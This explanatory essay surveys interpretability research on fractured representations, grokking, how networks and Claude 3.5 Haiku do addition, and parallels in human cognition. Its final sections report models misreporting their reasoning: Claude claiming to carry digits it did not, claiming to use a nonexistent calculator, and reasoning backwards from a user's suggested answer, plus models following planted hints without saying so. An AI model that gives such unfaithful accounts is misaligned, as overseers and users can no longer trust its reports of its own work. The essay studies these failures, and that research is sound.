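A later experiment tests the role of gradient descent more directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and added a second goal to the training. Two of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull experiment. The "UFO" of the title is a "unified factored organizer", a second network that learns to compress the activity of the first. In the picture-drawing version, it takes the pattern of one unit over all 65,536 pixels, squeezes it through a layer of only two units, and tries to rebuild it. A smooth, symmetrical pattern survives this much better than a patchwork does. The drawing network then trains on a combined loss:

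total loss = error in the picture + λ × error in rebuilding the patterns

The number λ sets how much the second goal counts. It starts at zero so the network can begin to learn the picture, then rises. The organiser updates its weights using only the parts of each pattern that it already rebuilds well. Otherwise it would gradually adapt to the drawing network's worst patterns, and training would not push the drawing network to improve them.

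Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. With ordinary gradient descent, they got the usual irregular patterns. With an organiser, more units were symmetrical, and some showed clear parts of the butterfly. The outcome varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of the improved networks also contained many near-duplicate units, so having regular patterns isn't quite the same as having one mechanism for each skill.

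Sheppard and colleagues then tried a task with a measurable result, division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, the whole numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. So 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. The team trained a small language-model-style network on half of the 9,312 possible problems and waited for it to grok the task, which they defined as getting at least 99% of the other half right.

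The usual way to speed up grokking is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly throughout training. The table gives the median number of training steps over eight runs, with and without weight decay. An attention link controls how much information the network takes from an earlier token.

| What the organiser compressed | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
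| Nothing (no organiser) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention link, over many problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's attention links, on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One unit, over many problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs succeeded) | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's units, on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

At best, the organiser made learning about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. The step counts don't include the computation the organiser needs, and Sheppard and colleagues tuned its settings by trial and error. Some of the benefit comes from restricting how varied the network's activity can be. An organiser with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing, still cut the steps to 33,000 when it compressed a layer's attention links.

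This is good evidence that backpropagation doesn't necessarily make a network disordered, since the more regular networks also learned by backpropagation. The top row of the table matters as much as the speed-ups, because all eight runs without an organiser still grokked the task, even with no weight decay. Ordinary gradient descent also found a general solution, though it took far longer.

### From a skull to a language model

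Kumar and colleagues treat the copied skull as a metaphor for a language model that answers every question well but is disorganized internally. They concede that the analogy is imperfect and that the networks are toys. The most important difference is that the network that copied the skull was trained on every pixel of its one picture. With no unfamiliar pixels to predict, it could not have improved its final score by learning a general rule about symmetry. A language model has to fit far more into its weights, so, as in Hinton's argument about compression, it has more to gain from reusing one mechanism.

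That argument is weaker for skills that come up rarely. Kumar and colleagues expect the most fracture where data is scarce, including at the edge of human knowledge, and they think models should be clumsy with new material there. Any fracture evidently hasn't stopped today's models from doing expert work, though it might still make them worse than they could be.

Kumar and colleagues' direct evidence consists mostly of odd failures. On all three tries, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave the correct total of 9 for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at chosen positions in a list but not words at chosen positions in a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one.

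These failures suggest that a skill works in one setting and not in another, but they don't show that the model has two separate mechanisms. GPT-3 might have had a single mechanism for adding and passed it the wrong numbers when the problem was about animals. An image generator might be able to add a thumb but be bad at drawing apes' hands. Researchers would have to find the mechanisms inside the model to tell these explanations apart.

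GPT-4 answers the chicken question correctly. Kumar and colleagues say it may have unified its ways of adding, or it may have had more practice and still be fractured underneath, like the copied skull. Both are possible, but if we count failures as evidence of fracture and don't count successes as evidence against it, behavioural tests alone can't refute the hypothesis.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies in which models represent counting, colours and the days of the week with simple, regular patterns of activity. They also cite a 2026 result in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when prompts were changed in ways that didn't alter their meaning. They suggest that models organise well-covered topics in a unified way and sparsely covered ones in fragments. This fits what they found in grokking, where a network reached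 a general solution only after much more training than it needed to fit its examples. Nobody has yet tested the idea properly in a large model.

### Clean units and fractured skills

Some researchers now think that networks are much tidier than they look. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata argues that most single units have an understandable function. The usual view had been that a network with too few units combines unrelated concepts in the same unit. The best-known example was a unit in an early image network that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now thinks that this unit was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

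Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each unit's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted the two directions separately. Roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, the project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's units found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

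A unit that seems to do a mixture of jobs has often grown from one job into nearby ones. During training, one unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak a response has to be before it is ignored.

Other work supports parts of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description using single units can be as sparse as one using a sparse autoencoder, and used single units to trace circuits. Cammarata and other Goodfire researchers followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that units are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

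*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a unit and what the unit contributes to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, is active for two unrelated topics, the writer of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it does the same job in both, helping to produce the word "John".

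Critics think Cammarata's conclusion goes too far. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units a model needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each unit makes sense by itself, explaining a large model's answer requires putting a great many of them together.

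A skill can be fractured even if each unit involved has a single, easily described job. Suppose GPT-3 had one set of units for adding up stationery and another for adding up animals. One unit might only detect that there are three chickens, and every other unit might have a job just as clear. The skill of adding would still be fractured, because the model would have two mechanisms when it only needs one.

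Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, and those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. So the model recalls the fact by several routes, each of which a researcher can interpret. This duplication isn't necessarily a defect, since it may make recall more reliable, but it means that a model can have interpretable units without having a single mechanism for recalling a fact.

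The findings are stronger evidence against entanglement. If most units keep unrelated concepts apart, one skill has fewer chances to disturb another, although skills could still interfere through the connections between units. The findings also weaken the analogy with the skull. The copy was striking because its units looked like a meaningless patchwork, and most units in a language model apparently don't.

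A better test would target a whole skill. Researchers could find the units that a model uses to add up pencils, switch them off, and see whether it can still add up chickens. Or they could teach the model a new way of adding, using only pencils, and see whether the improvement carries over to chickens. If the skill is unified, it should fail or improve in both settings. Even then, an unfamiliar mechanism might be hard to judge. Sheppard and colleagues admit that researchers can't yet reliably distinguish a fractured representation from one that is alien but works just as well.

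### People's knowledge is patchy too

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, the philosophical version of the idea, holds that networks' understanding falls short of the scientific ideal in three respects. For example, a network that has learned to predict the length of the day from the date and latitude might contain no quantity that corresponds to the tilt of the Earth's axis, so its internal variables wouldn't match the natural ones. It wouldn't explicitly derive its predictions from anything more basic, such as the geometry of a tilted globe. And it might use one approximation near the equator and another near the poles, with little to unify them.

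The hypothesis seems a fair description of many networks. But Freeborn compares them with a demanding ideal, which scientists reach with the help of equations, textbooks and centuries of other people's work. Most people's understanding of most things also falls short of it.

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, has argued since the 1980s that beginners have "knowledge in pieces". In his view, they have many small intuitions rather than a single theory of motion, right or wrong, and each intuition comes to mind only in some situations. One is that things have a stronger effect when they are closer. This works for fires and loudspeakers, but it can lead people to think that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the sun.

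In one of diSessa's interviews, a university student correctly explained that once a ball has left your hand, the only force on it, ignoring air resistance, is gravity. When the interviewer then asked what happens at the top of the throw, the student didn't use that explanation, and instead described an upward force from the hand that gravity gradually overcomes and balances at the highest point. Some researchers, such as Stella Vosniadou, think beginners' ideas are more coherent than diSessa says, so how fragmented they are isn't settled.

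In 1986, Mary Kaiser and colleagues found something in college students similar to GPT-3's trouble with chickens. They asked the students which way an object would go when it came out of a curved tube. It goes straight, but many people think it will keep curving. Students did better when asked about water coming out of a curved hose, which is the same problem in a familiar form. Solving the familiar version first didn't help them with the abstract one.

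People's arithmetic can also depend on the setting. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher and colleagues tested five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The children got 98% of the sums right while selling at their stalls, but only 37% when the researchers later set them similar sums as bare calculations. If a language model produced such a result, Kumar and colleagues would probably cite it as evidence of fracture. But behaviour alone doesn't show whether the children had two mechanisms for arithmetic or one that they couldn't apply to written symbols, and the same caution applies to language models.

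Kumar and colleagues liken the bred skull network to a human brain and the copy to a language model that imitates one, but nobody has shown that the human brain stores each skill only once. The experiment gives no evidence about which of the two networks people resemble.

Kumar and colleagues' better suggestion is that people are good at preventing and repairing fracture. Schools teach arithmetic before calculus, whereas a language model is trained on both from the start and may develop makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. A child who isn't ready for calculus finds it boring and ignores it. People can also reorganise what they know without new information, for example by realising that two maps show the same place.

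This is plausible, but it is speculation about people. The repair is also far from automatic, since Kaiser's students didn't notice that they had just solved the same problem in another form. Grokking is a kind of repair too, but it happens only while a network's weights are changing. So a released language model, unlike a person, can't merge two ideas years after learning them unless its developers train it again.

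## How does a network add two numbers, and can it say how?

Networks add numbers in several ways, and which one a network learns depends heavily on its training examples. At least one language model adds by a method that schools don't teach, yet when researchers asked how it got its answer, it described the school method. Addition is useful to study because researchers have traced it inside networks in unusual detail, and psychologists have studied for decades how people do it.

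### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where the numbers return to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126, which is 13 more than 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 55 comes after 54. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

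After about 1,400 passes through the examples, the network had memorised them but still did badly on new sums. At around 10,000 passes, it abruptly began to get nearly all the new sums right. This abrupt improvement is called grokking, and from the outside it looks like a sudden insight.

The change inside the network was gradual. Once Nanda and colleagues knew its final method, they went back to earlier stages of training, deleted that method's contribution to the output and measured how much worse the network did. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the deletion did steadily more harm, while the intact network's scores barely moved. So the network was already coming to rely on a general method, but leftover memorised material still spoiled its answers to new sums. Weight decay then removed that material by shrinking the weights, and the scores jumped.

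These networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity, but the networks that Sheppard and colleagues trained on division did grok without it, though very slowly. The pressure may therefore affect how soon a network finds a general method more than whether it can find one.

The method is to treat addition as rotation. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly round a circle, about 3.19° apart, then 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. Turning through both angles gives 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the position of 13. Returning to 0 after 112 takes no extra step, because a full turn ends where it began.

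A network can't literally turn anything, so it works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle. It combines them according to two standard formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 55 and 71, the first formula gives (−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the total, so a perfect match scores 1.

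One circle isn't enough, because 12 and 14 are so close to 13 that they score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles at once, with consecutive numbers spaced further apart on each. On the first, each number is 14 steps on from the one before, so 14 is well away from 13. But 21 is right next to 13, because eight jumps of 14 make 112 steps, one short of a full turn. On another circle, with jumps of 35 steps, 21 is nearly opposite 13. The table shows how some possible answers to 55 + 71 score on all five circles.

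| Possible answer | Jumps of 14 | Jumps of 35 | Jumps of 41 | Jumps of 42 | Jumps of 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Only the correct answer does well on every circle. If the circles count equally, no wrong answer scores higher than the 2.59 for 29.

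The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five circles from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five circles, the loss fell by 70%, so what their description left out was mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four circles each, and with spacings that differed between networks. Other researchers have since found small networks that solve the problem with a different calculation, nicknamed the "pizza" method, so training doesn't always lead to even the same general method.

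One procedure had replaced nearly 4,000 memorised answers. Wilkenfeld would count this as a gain in understanding, but a very narrow one. The network cannot add modulo 114 or connect its sums with anything else, so it is in much the same position as the navigator with the day-length formula.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else people write about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for it out of features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the results by changing features in the real model.

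"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two main paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum, as features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Combining the paths this way gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

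The network needs the lookup step because a feature typically adds up its inputs and switches on when the total is high enough, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the digits. If it switches on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because together those two pairs contain the same four digits and so have the same combined input. The lookup step recognises particular pairs of digits, much as people memorise that 6 + 9 is 15.

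The two paths are largely separate. When researchers strongly suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, and when they did the same for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both answers had the wrong last digit but the right tens digit.

The same lookup feature also works in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, a table of costs that rose by a fixed amount, and academic citations. In the astronomical table, the model had to predict when an observation would end. The observation began at 6 minutes past the hour, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted 45. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, which again means adding a 9 and a 6.

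The researchers used that citation for their most convincing test. They replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. The model uses the same component for sums, timetables and bibliographies, which is good evidence against the idea that a language model learns to add separately for every subject. GPT-3's trouble with adding up chickens had suggested that it might.

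This evidence is about one component, though, not all of the model's arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, the explanation covers a small part of what happens in the model, and they don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

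### The model's own account

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9. When they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The model had described the method taught in school, but the tracing showed that it had used an estimate and a lookup.

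Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and it learned to add because backpropagation strengthened whatever features produced correct sums. Nothing in this process made its explanation match its method. A student who writes "I carried the 1" has usually just done so, but a model can learn to write that sentence without carrying.

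This explanation is plausible, though the researchers inferred it from how training works and didn't test it. The model's account was also partly right, since the method it described and the one it used both rely on a memorised result for 6 + 9. It would even be a good answer to a child who asked why 36 + 59 is 95. So the model can explain addition correctly while misdescribing how it got its own answer.

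### One algorithm or a bag of tricks?

Researchers who have looked at other language models disagree about whether they have a proper method for addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each help a little. They examined four open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3). About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to do most of the arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of these units to a recognisable rule.

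The running example is 226 − 68. One unit responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Other units respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even. No single unit determines the answer, but many of them make 158 more likely, so it ends up as the most likely output.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When they instead switched off the units that should matter for a particular problem, 25 per layer were enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero. They also looked at copies of Pythia saved during training and found that the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign of the switch to a general method that occurs in grokking.

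Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a newer Llama model in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that these models represent a number as a point on a helix. The point is defined by a position on a line, which gives the number's size, and by positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle for 10, for example, 36 sits in the same place as 6 and 96. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix for the sum, much as Nanda's network combines angles.

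A line and four circles take nine numbers to describe. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for one of the numbers in a sum with this description, the replacement had 86% as much effect on the answer as the full activity did. A rival description of the same size, which used powers of the number instead of circles, had 37% as much effect. They also found that layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

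They couldn't show exactly how the layers combine the two helices, though, so their account of the adding step is still a guess. The evidence was also weaker for the Llama model. The helix described numbers less well when GPT-J had to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways as well.

The two accounts fit together better than their titles suggest, because one describes how a model represents numbers and the other describes what single units respond to. A unit that responds to the helix's circle with period 2 will appear to follow a rule about even numbers, and one that responds to the helix's line will appear to follow a rule about size. Some rules don't fit the helix as neatly, but much of the bag of heuristics could consist of units that respond to different parts of the same representation.

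A collection of partial answers can also amount to a sound method. In 36 + 59, one number is even and the other odd, so the sum is odd. Their remainders after division by 5 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5, so the sum is a multiple of 5. An odd multiple of 5 ends in 5, and the number ending in 5 that is closest to a rough estimate of 92 is 95. Engineers have built electronic circuits that calculate with remainders, because each remainder can be worked out separately, without carrying. These models' errors may have come from imprecision rather than the lack of a principle. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit additions right and the Llama model 98%, and Nikankin and colleagues found that wrong answers came less from missing rules than from rules that contributed too little to the right answer.

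Mistakes in multiplication offer another clue. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to do in a single step. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were usually close, with an average error of 1.1%. The tens digit was wrong in 3,542 answers, but in 92.7% of those it was still correctly odd or even. A wrong digit picked at random would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits are odd or even like the right one.

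We would expect this from a model that tracks odd and even separately from the exact digit and sometimes gets only the digit wrong. But two other Qwen models showed the pattern less strongly, at 68–70%, and small models from the Llama and Gemma families didn't show it at all. Bolton and colleagues also looked only at the models' answers, not at their internal computations. The result supports the circle account for one family of models and suggests that other families may do arithmetic differently.

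### Networks that learn to carry

Networks can still learn to carry. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small networks to add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits, or to do both. An earlier one-layer network had reached 99% accuracy but failed when one carry set off another, as in 555 + 446, so the researchers added many more such cases to the training data. After training, 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

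These networks have to write the first digit of the answer first, so they can't carry from right to left as children do. For 555 + 448, the first digit depends on whether a carry comes all the way from the last column. The networks deal with this by sorting the columns into three types. A column that adds up to 10 or more always carries, one that adds up to 8 or less never does, and one that adds up to exactly 9 carries only if it receives a carry from its right. Here the columns add up to 9, 9 and 13. The last one carries, so the middle one does, and so does the first. The network can then start its answer, 1003, with a 1.

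Quirke and colleagues found the components for this method in every accurate network that could add. In one network with 152 components, they kept only the 48 on their map and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy. When they kept 48 randomly chosen components instead, it got nothing right.

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) had already found that in other small networks the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, while the second decides where to carry and does it. He also reports suggestive signs of the same arrangement in three language models with about seven billion weights. So some language models may carry after all, perhaps alongside other methods.

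Even the layout of the problems can determine whether a network learns to carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network trained to multiply four-digit numbers in a single step got 89% exactly right with spaces between the digits, but only 1% without them. The successful networks represented the carry as an angle on a ring, and almost all of their errors were off by one.

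All these networks learned by backpropagation, including the ones that rotate, the ones that carry and the ones that fail, so the learning rule alone can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum and looks up the last digit instead of carrying. The training examples also matter a great deal. A network trained only on long additions with many difficult carries can improve its score only by getting the carries right. The ordinary text a language model learns from rarely contains long additions, and a good estimate and a memorised last digit are enough for short ones.

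### How people do arithmetic

People also have separate ways of working out rough and exact answers. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with extensive damage to the left side of his brain who could no longer do simple sums but still had a sense of roughly how large the answers should be. He accepted that 2 + 2 might be 5, but he rejected 2 + 2 = 9. In 2003 Cathy Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues reported a patient with nearly the reverse problem, who was very slow at estimating but much better at multiplication, which relies more on memorised facts.

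A 1999 experiment by Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues found a similar division in healthy people. They taught Russian–English bilinguals new sums in one of their languages and then tested them in the other. The switch slowed people down when they gave exact answers, but not when they picked the closer of two estimates. Brain scans showed more activity in areas linked to language during exact sums, and more in areas on both sides of the brain that deal with quantity during approximate ones. This suggests that people store exact sums partly as words but estimate without using words.

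People also seem to check separately whether an answer should be odd or even. In the 1980s Lester Krueger found that people reject a false product faster when it is odd but should be even, as in 7 × 8 = 55. They can do this without first working out the right answer. So people have rough counterparts to all the parts that researchers have found in language models: a sense of size, memorised facts about digits, and a check on odd and even.

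The biggest difference is in how the parts combine. An adult who adds 36 and 59 by carrying gets 95 without an estimate, though they may use one afterwards to check. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, neither of the two main paths can produce 95 by itself. People can also choose a method. Many would notice that 59 is nearly 60, add 36 and 60, and take away 1.

### Do people know how they did it?

People can usually report accurately that they carried a digit, because they hold the steps in mind one after another. In 1987, Robert Siegler tested reports of this kind by asking young children how they had solved each of a series of addition problems. When a child claimed to have counted up from the larger number, the time taken closely matched the number of counts needed. Even a five-year-old, then, can give a reliable account of a slow, deliberate method.

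People are less reliable at describing quick methods. In 1998 Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German eight-year-olds problems like 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation if you notice that the fives cancel out. Most of the children began to answer far too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said that they had. They reported the shortcut only later. Like Claude when it claimed to have carried the 1, the children described the standard method when they had used another.

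Adults also have trouble saying how they add. In 2001 Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found that adults' reports of how they did simple sums changed depending on whether the instructions hinted that people normally remember the answer or work it out. Catherine Thevenot and colleagues have argued that adults who believe they simply remember 3 + 2 are in fact counting, too fast to notice. Other psychologists disagree, and asking people how they add can't settle the dispute.

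So people make the model's mistake too. But the children's mistake was temporary, and most people who say they carried the 1 really did. Claude gave a wrong account of an ordinary sum that most adults could explain correctly. The fairest comparison may be with the arithmetic that people do in an instant. Nobody can describe how their brain gets 15 from 6 + 9, and the model likewise does all of 36 + 59 in an instant, with no written steps to look back on.

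### Many mechanisms at once

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz argue that these models' thinking is so strange because they run many unlike mechanisms in parallel. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of good circuits, shortcuts and memorised text, which mostly work independently and are combined only in the output. Their examples include the two paths in Claude's addition and the way the same model completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays. One path makes every sport more likely because the sentence mentions sport, while another links Jordan to basketball.

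They also cite a broader test by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models got worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but their logical reasoning held up fairly well. This suggests that memorised material and general skills are partly separate. Dehaene concluded the same about people from cases of brain damage.

The five circles in Nanda's network all do the same calculation with different spacings, rather like the hour and minute hands of a clock. The network needs several circles to give a precise answer, so they are parts of a single method and not a mixture of good and bad ones. Beckmann and Queloz call the circles a glimpse of parallel mechanisms, but this example doesn't support the claim.

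Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also use shortcuts and parallel processes. They think the real difference is that people can override a shortcut, and that people try to explain many things with few principles. They argue that models seem to have no central control that would stop a poor mechanism from overriding a good one. In one case they describe, researchers found a circuit that handles the logic of an argument correctly, but the model still tended to reject valid arguments with absurd premises because other mechanisms responded to the content.

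People do this too. They can override their first reaction, but often they don't. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people who had been told to judge only the logic accepted 89% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 56% when it wasn't.

The ability to override is still an advantage, and the research on addition shows little sign of it in a model that answers in one step. But it isn't fair to compare a model's instant answer with a person's considered one. A model that writes out its work can add column by column and then check the result against an estimate, which gives it some of the control that Beckmann and Queloz find missing. Having many mechanisms doesn't prevent a model from doing this, though how often models do it well is a separate question.

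Parallel mechanisms therefore don't separate networks from people. The evidence from arithmetic supports a narrower claim, that a language model may depend on combining partial answers where a person would follow one procedure from start to finish. People can also add roughly the way Claude does, for example when they rule out options on a multiple-choice test because they are too small or end in the wrong digit.

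## When a model explains its own answer, does it report what happened?

Models often misreport how they reached their answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried a 1 is one example. A self-explanation is a system's account of how it reached its own answer, and it is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. People also give unfaithful self-explanations, and psychologists have argued for half a century about how often.

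### A second computation

Suppose a language model answers "C" to a multiple-choice question and a user asks why. The model writes its explanation from a text that contains the question, its answer and the user's request. It can also draw on what it computed at earlier tokens, but nothing forces it to use the computation that produced "C". It can usually make up a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone, as a student could when defending someone else's exam answer.

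Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested small open models on 2,116 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence saying that an expert had settled on a particular wrong answer. Three of the models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was included. Asked why they had chosen it, these models mentioned the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of their explanations.

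This doesn't prove that the explanations were unconnected to the real cause, since a model might use the expert's opinion without mentioning it. So Eftekharizadeh examined the model's internal activity. In one test, copying activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation shifted a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said.

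In another test, a direction in the model's activity encoded the expert's choice, and changing that direction affected the explanation. In the strongest case, though, a direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61–76% as much effect as the real one. A fourth model passed one test, but the real edit and the control edit differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the link is "not established", which seems right. The link may exist, but the usual evidence for it can look good even when there is no link.

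The explanations can also be read more charitably. "Why did you choose C?" can mean "What made you choose it?" or "What makes it right?", and a student who replies with an argument for C hasn't necessarily misreported anything. Here, however, the expert's answer was always wrong, so the arguments for it can't have been good.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can help produce the answer. If a model multiplying 17 by 23 first writes "17 × 20 = 340", the 340 becomes part of the text it works from, and it only has to add 51. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore calls written reasoning faithful when the question affects the answer through the reasoning.

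A model can also settle on an answer first and write reasoning to fit it. Researchers check for this by tampering with the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues removed steps or made models answer early, to see whether the answers depended on the reasoning. The paper's own method is to insert an error and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning may not have affected the answer, although the model may also have detected the error.

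Lindsey and colleagues traced the features behind three pieces of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning. In the first, the model actually calculated the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model still reached the correct one.

In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one.

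In the third, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the cosine as 0.8. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.76. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning led to that answer instead.

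In this third case, the 0.8 did help produce the final 4, since the model then multiplied it by 5. So written reasoning can contribute to an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from.

### How often models leave out a hint

Tracing features is slow, so most researchers measure faithfulness by planting hints. If a hint changes a model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. In earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models in 41,832 runs and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models mentioned only 53.9% of the hints that exploited a tendency to agree with the user.

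How hard the hint is to use also matters. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. A simple hint stated the answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex one gave a calculation the model had to do to find the answer. All eleven followed simple hints, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the difference was 3 points.

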